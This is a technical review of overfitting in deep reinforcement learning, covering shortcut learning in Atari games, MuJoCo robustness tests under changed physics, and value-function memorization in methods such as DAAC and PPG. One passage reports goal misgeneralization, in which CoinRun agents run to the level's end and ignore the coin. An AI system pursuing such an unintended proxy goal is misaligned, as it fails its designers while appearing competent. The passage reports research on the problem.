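The explanation is shortcut learning, or relying on a feature that happens to go with the right answer in training. Pong's opponent moves up and down with the ball, so an agent that copies the opponent's height will usually be in the right place to return it. In the altered game, the opponent stands still when the ball is heading for the agent, and the agent misses. The agent also misses when the opponent is hidden. The shortcut can't be detected in the original game, because no action by the agent can separate the opponent's movement from the ball's.

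Delfosse and colleagues also tried importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence the agent's choice. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so an observer could easily conclude that the agent was aiming the ball past its opponent. Importance maps show which objects matter to the agent but not how it uses them, so finding the shortcut required changing the game.

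### Simplified games and human players

A person would call both the Pong and Kangaroo changes simplifications. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) studied such changes across more games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They trained several kinds of agent on the original games and tested them on easier versions, such as Pong with the weaker opponent and Freeway with stopped cars. The performance of one algorithm, IMPALA, fell by more than 50% in 10 of 15 games. IMPALA is an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of a game in parallel.

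Human players showed no comparable drop. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions. The main text gives the number of participants as 134 without explaining the difference. The discrepancy is too small to affect the overall comparison, but 128 is the better figure to cite because the appendix shows how it was reached.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, extended these tests by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, which lets testers edit the rules directly. In Kangaroo, for instance, testers can move the ladders, whose positions aren't stored in the console's memory. The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of the games for 10 million steps, with three runs each, and tested them on altered versions without further training. Most changes lowered the score, and improvements were rare.

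This average is harder to interpret than the 2025 result because the alterations include new colours, dynamics and rewards, not just simplifications. No agent could know without further training that a bonus had become a penalty, for example. The proposed protocol also includes only the agent's scores before and after the change, without those of a control agent trained on the altered game. Training that control now takes little compute, as PPO can train on one of the rewritten games for 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

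### Prior knowledge and unfamiliar screens

There are two objections to these tests. The first is that people know about roads, balls and ladders before they play an Atari game, whereas the agent's network starts from random numbers. The second is that a person recognizes a black car as a car, but for a network that has only seen coloured cars it is a new kind of input, and nothing in training established that colour is irrelevant. On this view, a failure shows that the agent lacks human experience, and "overfitting" is the wrong word for it.

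The objection weakens the comparison with people, as does the way the experiments were run. In the 2025 study, every person played the original game before the altered one, so they had more practice by the time they started the altered version. The page introducing an altered game could also mention the change, which no agent was told about. A fairer comparison would vary the order of the games and give no hints.

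People also started from lower scores than the agents in some games. In the 2024 Pong test, people averaged −13.7 in the original game and −12.2 in the altered one, where PPO scored about the same (−12.6). PPO had scored well in the original game, so people generalized better in this test only as measured by the change in score.

However, the case for overfitting can be made without comparing agents to people. Agents trained with the weaker Pong opponent, or with moving shields in Space Invaders, did well despite having no more prior knowledge than the agents that failed. This shows that the altered games were learnable, but it doesn't show that an agent could have inferred the right behaviour from the original game alone.

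In Freeway, an earlier copy of the network did better than the final copy in the two flavours with buses, although buses were equally unfamiliar to both. In Amidar, agents whose training games began with 50 random actions did nearly twice as well as agents trained without them. Neither group had seen the unreachable test states or had any human knowledge of the game. The agents differed in how closely training had fitted them to one narrow range of situations.

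Unfamiliar pixels also explain the effects of some changes less well than others. Recolouring the cars in Freeway lowered PPO's score by 22%. Making the cars travel at equal speeds lowered it by 35%, although every object looked the same as before. The frozen opponent in Pong was likewise an ordinary paddle in an ordinary position, and only its relation to the ball was new.

Whether a failure is due to the agent or its training matters less to someone deciding how to use the agent. If it fails to return the ball in an altered version of Pong, that refutes the claim that it can return the ball in Pong, even if training only on the original game could not have prepared any agent for the change.

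### A wrong target that held-out levels do not reveal

Agents can also learn shortcuts in a game with any number of levels. CoinRun's coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent that has learned to run to the end earns the same reward as one that has learned to fetch the coin. Both would pass the standard test, and even the best CoinRun agents could have been pursuing either goal.

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by moving the coin. According to the HackAtari paper, agents trained on the ordinary game had learned to run to the end of the level instead of going to the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

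A change to the corridor example shows why training on more levels doesn't help. Suppose the generator always puts the lamp on the left and varies only the wall colour. One policy walks towards the lamp and another always walks left. Both have a return of 1.0 on every corridor the generator can make, so both have a generalization gap of 0, whether they trained on ten corridors or ten million. If a tester moves the lamp to the right, the first policy still scores 1.0 and the second scores 0. Training on every level CoinRun's generator can make would leave the same ambiguity.

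This is a different failure from the one the CoinRun level curves measure. An agent that has memorized 100 levels tends to die or get stuck on a new one, whereas an agent with the wrong goal clears the obstacles and reaches the end without the coin. Both earn nothing if they miss the coin, so the return alone can't distinguish them. A tester who moves the coin should therefore record separately how often the agent gets the coin, reaches the end without it, or dies.

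The objection to the black cars also applies to the moved coin, since nothing in training indicated which of the two goals was intended. But here the designer can remove the ambiguity by having the generator vary the coin's position during training. Held-out levels from the new generator would then reveal an agent that only runs to the right, because it would miss the coin on many of them.

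## Testing control policies with new starting states and physics

In continuous control, an agent sets physical quantities such as forces instead of choosing from a list of joystick actions. Researchers mostly study it with simple bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a single leg, Walker2d a pair of legs, HalfCheetah a flat two-legged runner, Ant a four-legged body and Humanoid a rough human figure. At each step, the agent observes the body's joint angles and speeds and chooses a torque, or turning force, for each joint. It earns reward for moving forward and loses a little for using large torques. In most tasks, it also gets a bonus for every step before it falls.

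The standard tasks have no levels to hold out for testing, and every episode starts in almost the same way. According to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the tasks, a Hopper episode starts from a fixed upright pose, with random noise of at most 0.005 added to each position and velocity. For a joint angle, that is 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees. The episode ends as soon as the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians (11 degrees) or sinks to little more than half its starting height, so an agent can train for millions of steps without ever having to get up from a fall.

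According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the MuJoCo tasks appear in hundreds if not thousands of papers, and the best methods can now solve even the most complex of them. The standard score doesn't show whether an agent that has solved Hopper could keep hopping after a push or with a heavier torso, so a tester has to make those changes deliberately.

### Pushing a trained walker

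In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues trained very simple policies on six of the tasks. Their linear policy computes each torque as a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. Their radial-basis policy applies a sine function to random mixtures of the observations, then takes a weighted sum of the results. It amounts to a two-layer neural network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights. The table compares the two policies' returns with published scores for neural networks trained with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO.

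| Task | Linear | Radial-basis | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The radial-basis policy beat the neural networks in five tasks, and the linear policy was never more than 14% behind them. In these results, both simple policies applied their average torque. With the random variation used in training, the radial-basis policy led in only three tasks. The neural scores also came from a public results page, not from the same experiment. The table shows that a high score on these tasks can be achieved with a much simpler policy than the complexity of the bodies suggests, but it doesn't establish that simple policies are better.

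The policies worked only when the motion stayed close to what they had been trained on. The walker walked well from an upright start, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back to its original heading after the experimenters changed it.

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained agents under three conditions to find out what would help. Some trained on the standard task. For others, the episode didn't end after a fall, but they still started in nearly the same pose each time. For the rest, the episode also continued after a fall, and they started in varied poses, such as lying on the ground. None of the agents trained with pushes. In the test, every agent began with the same position and velocity. The researchers then pushed the hopper or walker along its direction of travel for half a second, or turned the swimmer by up to 90 degrees, and measured how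 far each agent travelled.

Agents trained from varied poses did best. The varied starts may not account for the whole difference, because the redesigned tasks also changed the reward and, in some cases, the body's mass and strength. The result also doesn't show that these agents could handle any surprise. A walker that has often started on the ground has practised getting up, so a push that knocks it over puts it in a familiar state. That practice is useful in a robot, but testing how well the agent copes with unfamiliar states would require a different disturbance.

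Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested a controller that receives no observations. It moves each joint along a sine wave computed in advance, so it is open-loop, like the Brute's action sequences. With about a dozen adjustable parameters, it performed about as well as PPO over five MuJoCo tasks, but worse than soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method that also rewards the policy for varying its actions.

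Random pushes lowered the sine-wave controller's score. Noise in one sensor could not affect the controller, but it lowered the scores of all the learned policies. SAC agents trained with this noise learned to ignore the sensor and still scored well, so the ordinary SAC agents depended on a signal they did not need.

Raffin and colleagues then moved both controllers from a simulator to a real four-legged robot. SAC's speed fell from 0.81 to 0.04 metres per second, while the sine-wave controller's fell from 0.55 to 0.36, so the faster controller in simulation was the slower one on the robot. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in a simulator without realistic motors.

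### Training on more starting states

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau measured how the gap depends on the number of training seeds. In their tasks, a seed fixes the starting state and, if the task has a target, the target's position. They averaged each result over five training runs.

In Acrobot, where a two-link pendulum has to swing its tip above a bar, DQN-type agents overfitted when trained on few seeds but generalized well from about ten. In Cartpole, where the task is to balance a pole on a moving cart, agents showed no generalization gap when they received four numbers describing the cart and pole, but clearly overfitted when they received the screen image instead. PPO generalized well in Reacher, where an arm reaches for a target, but needed about five seeds to do so in Thrower, where an arm throws a ball into a box.

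These numbers are far smaller than the thousands of levels CoinRun agents needed, probably because a seed here changes only a few quantities. Agents needed many more seeds when Zhang, Ballas and Pineau complicated the task slightly by putting five boxes in random places and telling the agent which one to hit, and PPO still overfitted with 100. The three also found larger gaps in Reacher and Thrower when the agent's network had to predict the next state and reward too.

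The researchers then made the Thrower test harder, either by multiplying the starting state by up to 100 or by adding random noise to the agent's observations. Returns in Thrower are negative, so those closer to zero are better.

| Training seeds | Ordinary starts | Starting state × 100 | Observation noise (variance 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −110.3 | −114.8 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −84.8 | −100.0 |
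| 5 | −52.8 | −64.5 | −106.3 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −70.7 | −103.0 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −58.9 | −93.7 |

Increasing the number of training seeds from 1 to 100, which gave the agents more varied starts, improved the return by 51 points from both ordinary and stretched starts. With noisy observations, the return improved by only 21 points.

Simulated bodies vary in only a few ways, so Zhang, Ballas and Pineau also built tasks from natural images. The agent starts at the centre of a hidden picture, either a handwritten digit or a small photograph. Each move uncovers a square patch, and the agent then guesses which of ten classes the picture belongs to. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the agent fails after 100 steps. A gap between training and test performance remained even with 10,000 training images, and it was larger than that of a classifier that saw whole digits. The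 researchers suggest this is because one picture can appear in many partly uncovered versions.

Under the rules as described, an agent that guessed at random would almost certainly name the right class within 100 tries, so an agent that fails must be repeating wrong answers. This gap may therefore reflect how often agents get stuck as well as how well they recognize new images. The same researchers also tested for memorization by randomizing the rewards in their tasks, and found that agents trained on a single seed could learn even the random rewards.

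### Interpolation and extrapolation

An agent that is pushed may get back to a state where its old policy works, but an agent whose body mass changes cannot, because every torque now has a different effect. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested agents on changes to the physics of six tasks. They distinguish interpolation, coping with physical settings similar to those in training, from extrapolation, coping with settings outside the training range.

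Each task came in three versions. The default version never varies. In the random version, every episode draws each physical quantity from an interval around its default value. The extreme version draws from the intervals on either side of that one. For Hopper, the ranges were:

| Quantity | Default | Random | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.75 | 0.60–0.90 | 0.40–0.60 or 0.90–1.10 |
| Torso density | 1,000 | 750–1,250 | 500–750 or 1,250–1,500 |
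| Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | 0.2–0.5 or 1.1–1.4 |

Packer and colleagues trained most agents for 15,000 episodes, tested them on 1,000, and recorded how often they reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres. The interpolation score is the success rate of agents trained and tested on the random version. The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of three success rates: agents trained on the default version and tested on the random one, the same agents tested on the extreme version, and agents trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one.

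The experiment compared plain A2C and PPO with two methods designed to generalize. EPOpt trains on all episodes at first, then only on the worst 10%, so the policy has to handle the hardest settings. RL² uses a network with memory that lasts over several episodes, so the agent can work out the current physics and adapt. The other agents used a simple network without memory. The table gives average percentage success rates over the six tasks.

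| Method | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| RL² with A2C | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Packer and colleagues conclude that the plain algorithms generalize better than the specialized ones. That is true of RL² and of EPOpt with A2C, but mainly because these methods often failed to learn even the default task. EPOpt with PPO is an exception. It has the best interpolation score of all and a clear lead over plain PPO, though most of its lead in extrapolation comes from Pendulum, where plain PPO scored 0. Over the other five tasks, the extrapolation scores average 60.2 for EPOpt with PPO and 58.0 for PPO. It is safer to conclude that plain algorithms trained on a range of settings could usually handle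 that range, but succeeded less often outside it.

Hopper shows why a low interpolation score isn't necessarily evidence of overfitting. PPO succeeded in 85.5% of episodes when it trained and tested on the default version, and in only 39.7% when it trained and tested on the random one. The second group of agents met new settings in every episode and had no fixed set to memorize. The physics was not hopelessly difficult either, since EPOpt with PPO succeeded in 80.8% of episodes on the same range with the same network. Plain PPO had simply learned the range badly. (Results varied a lot between the five runs, with standard deviations of 17 and 29 points.)

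Extreme settings can be easier than ordinary ones. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, PPO scored 84.1% on interpolation and 90.2% on extrapolation. The extreme settings include many cars with strong engines, which get up the hill in a few steps, so the higher score doesn't show that the agent is especially good at extrapolating.

### Designing a test

Good quantities to vary are those likely to differ when someone uses the agent, such as mass, friction, motor strength, link length and gravity. Varying them over a wide range doesn't guarantee a demanding test. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, give the example of a hidden wind that pushes an agent across a grid. An agent that walks along the downwind wall moves the same way with or without the wind, because the wall stops the wind from pushing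 it any further.

Smirnov and colleagues measured how much knowing the wind improved predictions of the next position. Averaged evenly over the grid, the improvement was 0.87 nats, a unit of information. At the positions that randomly moving agents reached, it was only 0.08, largely because an agent's position already reflected the wind. The study did not train policies, but a tester can apply the same idea by replaying the same actions from the same states under the old and new physics. This shows whether the change makes any difference in the states the agent visits.

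*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies body mass or ground friction by 1.5^λ, with λ evenly spaced from −2 to 2, so the multipliers run from 0.44 to 2.25. On this scale, halving and doubling are changes of equal size. Agents train on multipliers from 0.66 to 1.52 and are tested on multipliers from 0.44 to 0.53 and from 1.95 to 2.25. The gaps between these ranges keep every test setting well outside the training range.

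Evaluations should report results inside and outside the training range separately. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) trains agents on multipliers from 0.75 to 2.00 and tests them on values drawn evenly from 0.50 to 2.50. About 62% of these test values lie inside the training range, so an agent could have a respectable average while failing on all the others. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) avoids this by reporting separately on settings inside, below and above the training range, which also shows whether the agent copes with heavy bodies but not light ones.

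As with altered games, it's best to change one quantity at a time before combining changes. The extreme version of Packer and colleagues' tasks changes several quantities together without first changing each one alone.

A heavier torso takes more energy to move, which lowers the return even if the body walks just as far. A score based on a fixed goal, such as walking 20 metres, can be compared across bodies.

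An agent may do worse under changed physics because it overfit or because the new physics is harder. The basic control, as with altered Atari games, is to train a second agent on the changed physics and see how well it does. An agent that receives the true masses and frictions as extra inputs gives another estimate of what is achievable. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) includes such an agent in its comparisons.

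A test can occasionally change a body's physics without making the task harder. A longer pendulum swings more slowly and needs more torque, but if its motor is stronger in proportion, the task is the same in different units. Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, rescaled a trained policy's inputs and outputs to fit such bodies, and it lost no performance. If the original policy does worse on one of them without rescaling, the drop can't be because the body is harder to control.

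### Walker2d worked through

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) trained PPO agents on the standard Walker2d task and then tested them under changed conditions. Two of the changes they tested were adding random noise to the agent's torques and varying the mass, wind, friction and gravity in each episode. They also trained control agents with each of these changes. Every figure is an average over 12 trained agents, with 20 test episodes each.

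As with the Atari games, H is the standard agent's score in the original task, T is its score in the altered task, and S is the control agent's score in the altered task.

| | Noisy torques | New physics |
|---|---|---|
| H | 3,679 | 3,725 |
| T | 2,096 | 3,229 |
| S | 3,044 | 2,985 |
| Total fall (H − T) | 1,583 | 496 |
| Due to difficulty (H − S) | 635 | 740 |
| Due to training (S − T) | 948 | −244 |

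With noisy torques, about 60% of the drop in score came from having trained without noise. Control agents with the same bodies and the same noise kept much more of their score.

The control agents had trained on varied physics, but with new physics they did slightly worse than the agents that hadn't, and Zhao and colleagues found no clear benefit from training with the variation. This comparison therefore provides no evidence that overfitting caused the fall of 496 points. It doesn't rule overfitting out, though, because the control agents may have needed more than their 4 million steps to learn the varied physics.

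When the control is doubtful, scores from different points in training can help, as they did in Freeway. Zhao and colleagues tested Walker2d agents throughout training and combined their returns across several strengths of disturbance. The test score first rose with the training return, then fell as training continued, a decline that harder physics can't explain.

They also compared seven variants of PPO and found that those with higher training returns tended to be less robust. The correlation was negative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and disturbance. But with only seven variants, an individual correlation has to be beyond about ±0.75 to be statistically significant, and only three of the 20 were. This is enough evidence to reject training return as a measure of robustness, but not to predict that the method with the highest training return will be the least robust.

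### Results from 2025 and 2026

Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (June 2026) report in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that PPO still overfits to a single physical setting. They trained PPO for 30 million steps on the default versions of four MuJoCo tasks, then tested it on 100 settings in which two quantities, usually torso mass and floor friction, ranged from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values. Its training return levelled off at a high value, but its return on the new settings stayed well below that.

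For comparison, they trained PPO on 26 settings, the default and 25 others from the same range. They also tested their own method, which trains only on the default physics but adds terms to the reward. An evolutionary search adjusts these terms based on how well the resulting policies score on the 25 other settings. The table gives average test returns over five runs.

| Task | PPO, default physics | PPO, 26 settings | Added reward terms, default physics |
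|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

The agents trained on 26 settings had higher average returns than default-trained PPO in every task, and twice its return in Hopper, so harder physics alone doesn't explain why default-trained PPO did badly. They trained for longer, at 50 million steps, but default-trained PPO had already stopped improving. In InvertedPendulum and Hopper, the difference is large compared with the variation between runs, but it is much less certain in HalfCheetah and Ant.

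Usaratniwart and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for their method after correcting for eight comparisons, which lowered the p-value threshold to 0.00625. But with five runs per method, the smallest p-value their test can produce is 2/252, or 0.0079, which is what they got against default-trained PPO in InvertedPendulum and Hopper. No result could have met the threshold, so the lack of significance reflects the number of runs more than the method's performance.

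A larger problem is that the search trains 60 candidate policies in each of up to 100 rounds and keeps the best one each time. This takes up to 490 million training steps, and Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of many policies might explain the gain even without the new rewards.

They also tested each policy on a grid of settings that went up to 4.5 times the normal values. The agents their method produced usually coped when one quantity went beyond the range used in the search, but they did much worse when both quantities went beyond it. A test that changes only one quantity at a time would not have shown this.

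The objection about prior knowledge applies here as it did to the Atari tests. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) states that generalizing from a few physical settings is impossible without prior knowledge, but that engineers often know the equations that govern a body and can build that knowledge into the training.

Some policies cope with changed physics. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) notes that a robust policy often still works when quantities such as gravity or the length of a string change gradually. *RL-100* (2025) reports real robots that kept working in physical conditions they hadn't trained on. One pushed a block successfully in every attempt after a substantial change in surface friction, and another, trained to pour nuts, succeeded in 90% of attempts at pouring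 water. These robots also learned from human demonstrations, so their results don't show how an agent trained from scratch in one simulator would do.

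## Overfitting in the value function

The tests described so far can show that an agent has overfitted, but not which part of it is responsible. In an actor-critic method such as PPO, the critic is one possible source. The policy can often choose a good action from what is on the screen, but the critic has to predict the return, which can depend on parts of the level that the agent has not reached.

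Suppose a platform game gives a reward of 10 for reaching a goal on the far right and nothing for anything else. Two of its levels look alike at the start, except that one has a black background and the other a blue one. The goal is 100 steps away in the black level and 400 in the blue one. With a discount of 0.999, the values at the start are:

Black level: 10 × 0.999^100 ≈ 9.05
Blue level: 10 × 0.999^400 ≈ 6.70

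The best first action in both levels is to move right, so the policy can ignore the background. A critic that ignores it can do no better than predict the average value, 7.87, which is off by 1.17 in each level. To do better, the critic has to associate the black background with a value of 9.05 and the blue background with 6.70. This association holds in these two levels but doesn't help in any other, because the background is unrelated to a level's length.

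Raileanu and Fergus (2021) identified this asymmetry between policy and value in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. It arises in games that show only part of the level at a time. If the whole level is visible, a critic can in principle work out the distance to the goal without recognizing the level. Their example is two levels of the Procgen game Ninja, which a PPO agent finished in 24 and 50 steps. The values at the start are then 9.76 and 9.51, so telling these levels apart helps a critic much less than in the example above. Values probably differ more between levels early in training, when the agent finishes some levels and fails others.

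### How level features reach the policy

PPO agents that learn from images usually have a single network. Its image layers turn the screen into a list of numbers, called features. Two small output layers, or heads, read the same features, and one outputs the action probabilities while the other outputs the value. Training maximizes a combined objective:

J = J_policy − α₁ × (predicted value − target value)² + α₂ × entropy

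Training to reduce the value error changes the image layers as well as the value head. If detecting a black background reduces that error, the image layers will learn to detect it, and the policy head will receive that feature. The policy head could ignore the feature, but training doesn't require it to. If the first jump comes after 12 steps in the black level and 15 in the blue one, the policy can use the background to time the jump. It would then jump in the wrong place in a new level with a black background.

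Raileanu and Fergus found signs that critics recognize levels. In one Ninja level, the value predicted by a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, although the screen did not show the distance to the goal. An agent trained on 10,000 levels showed no such trend. They also trained PPO agents on six sets of levels, ranging in size from 200 to 10,000. In most games, agents trained on more levels had larger value errors and did better on new levels.

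A small value error on the training levels is therefore no evidence that an agent will generalize. But the correlation does not show that an accurate critic harms the policy, because adding levels both makes values harder to memorize and improves the policy for the reasons discussed earlier. Testing for such harm requires changing the critic while keeping the levels the same.

### Timers and backgrounds as cues

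A policy can also learn to rely on irrelevant cues without the influence of a critic. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that come to depend on image features irrelevant to how the game works. In their example, the *Sonic the Hedgehog* benchmark, importance maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. The timer correlates with progress because the game is deterministic, and the background shifts as the character runs.

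Importance maps can be misleading, as they were in Pong, so Song and colleagues also changed what the agent could see. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer still reached a training reward of 5,000. Since it could not see the character or any obstacle, it must have been using the scoreboard to time its actions, much as the Brute replayed a fixed sequence. Blacking out the scoreboard during training raised the average reward on new levels by only about 10%, from 1,052 to 1,141 with the Nature network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

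To isolate the effect, Song and colleagues built tasks in which every level has the same rules and only the observation differs. Each observation combines two parts:

observation = h(f(state), g_level(state))

The function f represents features that are the same in every level, such as the appearance of the character and the obstacles, while g represents features that change between levels, such as the background. Any gap in performance between training levels and new ones must therefore come from how the agent uses g.

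In a small example of this, an agent receives two numbers and should output the state s. The first number is always s, while the second is s in some levels and −s in others. The policy multiplies the numbers by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. If the agent trains on one level where both numbers equal s, any weights that add up to 1 give the correct output. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the error, changes them equally and ends with both at 0.5. In a level where the second number is −s, the output is then 0.5s − 0.5s = 0, and the agent does nothing. Adding that level to the training set leaves only one solution, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

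Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent must leave such a gap in a simple linear control problem. Their proof involves no critic, so even completely eliminating overfitting in the value function would leave some observational overfitting.

### Separate networks and advantages

According to Raileanu and Fergus, replacing the shared network with separate networks for the actor and the critic fails on its own because the policy objective gives a signal too sparse and noisy to train the image layers to extract useful features. The value error gives a denser signal, and without it the policy network loses much of its training signal.

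They replaced it with the advantage, which is the extra return from taking a particular action instead of following the current policy. Suppose the agent wastes its first step in the two-level example. The delay reduces the return by 0.009 in the black level and 0.007 in the blue one. These advantages differ by about 0.002, a thousandth of the difference between the two values. Since training squares the errors, failing to tell the levels apart adds a million times less to the loss when the network predicts advantages instead of values.

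Their method, Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic (DAAC), has a value network and a policy network. The policy network has a second head that predicts the advantage of each action, and the value network supplies the estimates it learns from. The policy network maximizes:

J_DAAC = J_policy + α_s × entropy − α_a × (predicted advantage − estimated advantage)²

An extended version, IDAAC, adds an adversarial objective. A small network, the discriminator, predicts which of two observations from the same episode came first, given their features. The image layers of the policy network are trained to bring the discriminator's prediction as close as possible to 50–50. If this succeeds, the features no longer reveal how far the agent is through the level, so they carry less information about the level's length.

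Raileanu and Fergus followed the standard protocol for Procgen's easy games, with ten runs per method. With PPO's score set to 100, DAAC averaged 131 on the training levels and 162 on new ones. IDAAC, which adds an adversarial objective to DAAC, averaged 132 and 164. The standard deviations were about 6, so the added objective made little or no difference on average.

The average owes a lot to BigFish and Plunder, where IDAAC scored more than four times as much as PPO on new levels. In the median game, it scored about 36% more. The scores for individual games also show that a better test score did not always come with a smaller gap:

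| Game | PPO, train | PPO, test | Gap | IDAAC, train | IDAAC, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 3.3 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 4.1 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 1.6 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Jumper | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Ninja | 7.3 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| Climber | 6.9 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 10.2 | 8.3 | 1.9 |

In the 16 games, IDAAC's gap was smaller than PPO's in nine, equal in three and larger in four. In Maze, it shrank almost entirely because the training score fell. Raileanu and Fergus used Jumper, Ninja and Climber to illustrate how critics memorize levels, because these games show only part of the level and their levels vary a lot in length. Yet the gap did not shrink in any of the three. IDAAC played them better than PPO on both training and new levels, which suggests that it learned more effectively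 overall.

Raileanu and Fergus tested two ablations of DAAC, versions of the method with one component changed. One kept the separate value network but had the policy network predict values instead of advantages. The other kept the advantage head but used a single network for both policy and value. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels in most games, and Raileanu and Fergus conclude that value gradients make the policy overfit. But both ablations also did worse on the training levels, where recognizing a level should help, so overfitting cannot fully explain the results.

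The size of DAAC's improvement is also uncertain. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reran DAAC with the released code and could reproduce the published scores only by using different settings for different games. With one setting for all games, DAAC's average on new levels was 137% of PPO's, and IDAAC's was 130%.

### Training the critic in its own phase

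Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, started from a different problem with shared networks. The policy and value objectives can pull the same weights in different directions, so progress on one undoes progress on the other. A shared network also forces both objectives to make the same number of passes over each batch of experience. Their algorithm, Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG), alternates between two phases:

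1. In the policy phase, PPO updates a policy network and a separate value network for 32 rounds of play. The agent stores the states it visits and the value targets.
2. In the auxiliary phase, an extra value head on the policy network learns to predict the stored targets, usually in six passes over the data. A penalty on any change in the action probabilities keeps the policy's behaviour nearly the same. The value network trains on the stored data too.

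PPG therefore deliberately puts value information into the policy network, which DAAC avoids. Cobbe and colleagues found that this transfer was essential in Procgen, and that PPO with fully separate networks did badly. They also found that the policy did best with about one pass over each batch, while the value function benefited from more. PPO's usual three passes seem to be a compromise between the two. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance.

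Having two networks mattered much less than the timing of the value updates. In one variant, a single network computed both the policy and the value function, but the value error could not change the shared layers during the policy phase. This variant did almost as well as the version with two networks.

These experiments measured how quickly agents learned and did not test them on levels held out from training. In later tests by Raileanu and Fergus, PPG reached 145% of PPO's score on training levels and 152% on new ones. PPG was therefore ahead of DAAC on training levels, although Raileanu and Fergus describe DAAC in their text as better on both. Mohanty and colleagues report that the top two teams in the generalization category of the 2020 Procgen competition both used variations of PPG.

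### Why critics memorize

Most critics use temporal-difference learning. As in DQN, each update moves a value estimate towards a target that includes the network's own prediction for the next state, a method called bootstrapping.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, suspected that bootstrapping encourages memorization. In three Atari games, they measured whether an update at one state also improved predictions for the states just before and after it. When a network learned to copy the values of a trained agent, updates helped at states up to about ten steps away. With ordinary DQN-style learning, the benefit was more than ten times smaller, so the network was learning each state more or less separately. Relying more on actual rewards and less on bootstrapping made the updates for neighbouring states more alike.

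Bengio and colleagues also tested agents on partly hidden images like those used by Zhang, Ballas and Pineau. With enough training images, value-based agents whose updates carried over less from one image to another tended to have larger generalization gaps. But when the researchers pooled training sets of all sizes, the correlation was too weak to show a clear trend.

A mathematical reason comes from Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. They split a value function into components that vary more or less sharply from one state to the next. In a simplified model where the agent stores a separate value for every state, the error in component i after training time t is:

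error_i(t) = error_i(0) × exp(−t(1 − γλ_i))

Here λ_i is close to 1 for a component that hardly changes between successive states, and −1 for one that flips sign at every step. With a discount γ of 0.999, the error shrinks at a rate of 0.001 for a constant component and 1.999 for a flipping one, so the agent learns sharp local differences about 2,000 times faster than the overall level of the values. If it learned from actual returns, it would learn every component at the same rate.

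A neural network has to treat neighbouring states separately from the start if it fits the sharp differences between them first. In experiments on tasks with frequent rewards, Lyle and colleagues found that value-based networks generalized less between states than networks with random weights. Networks trained only to improve a policy generalized more.

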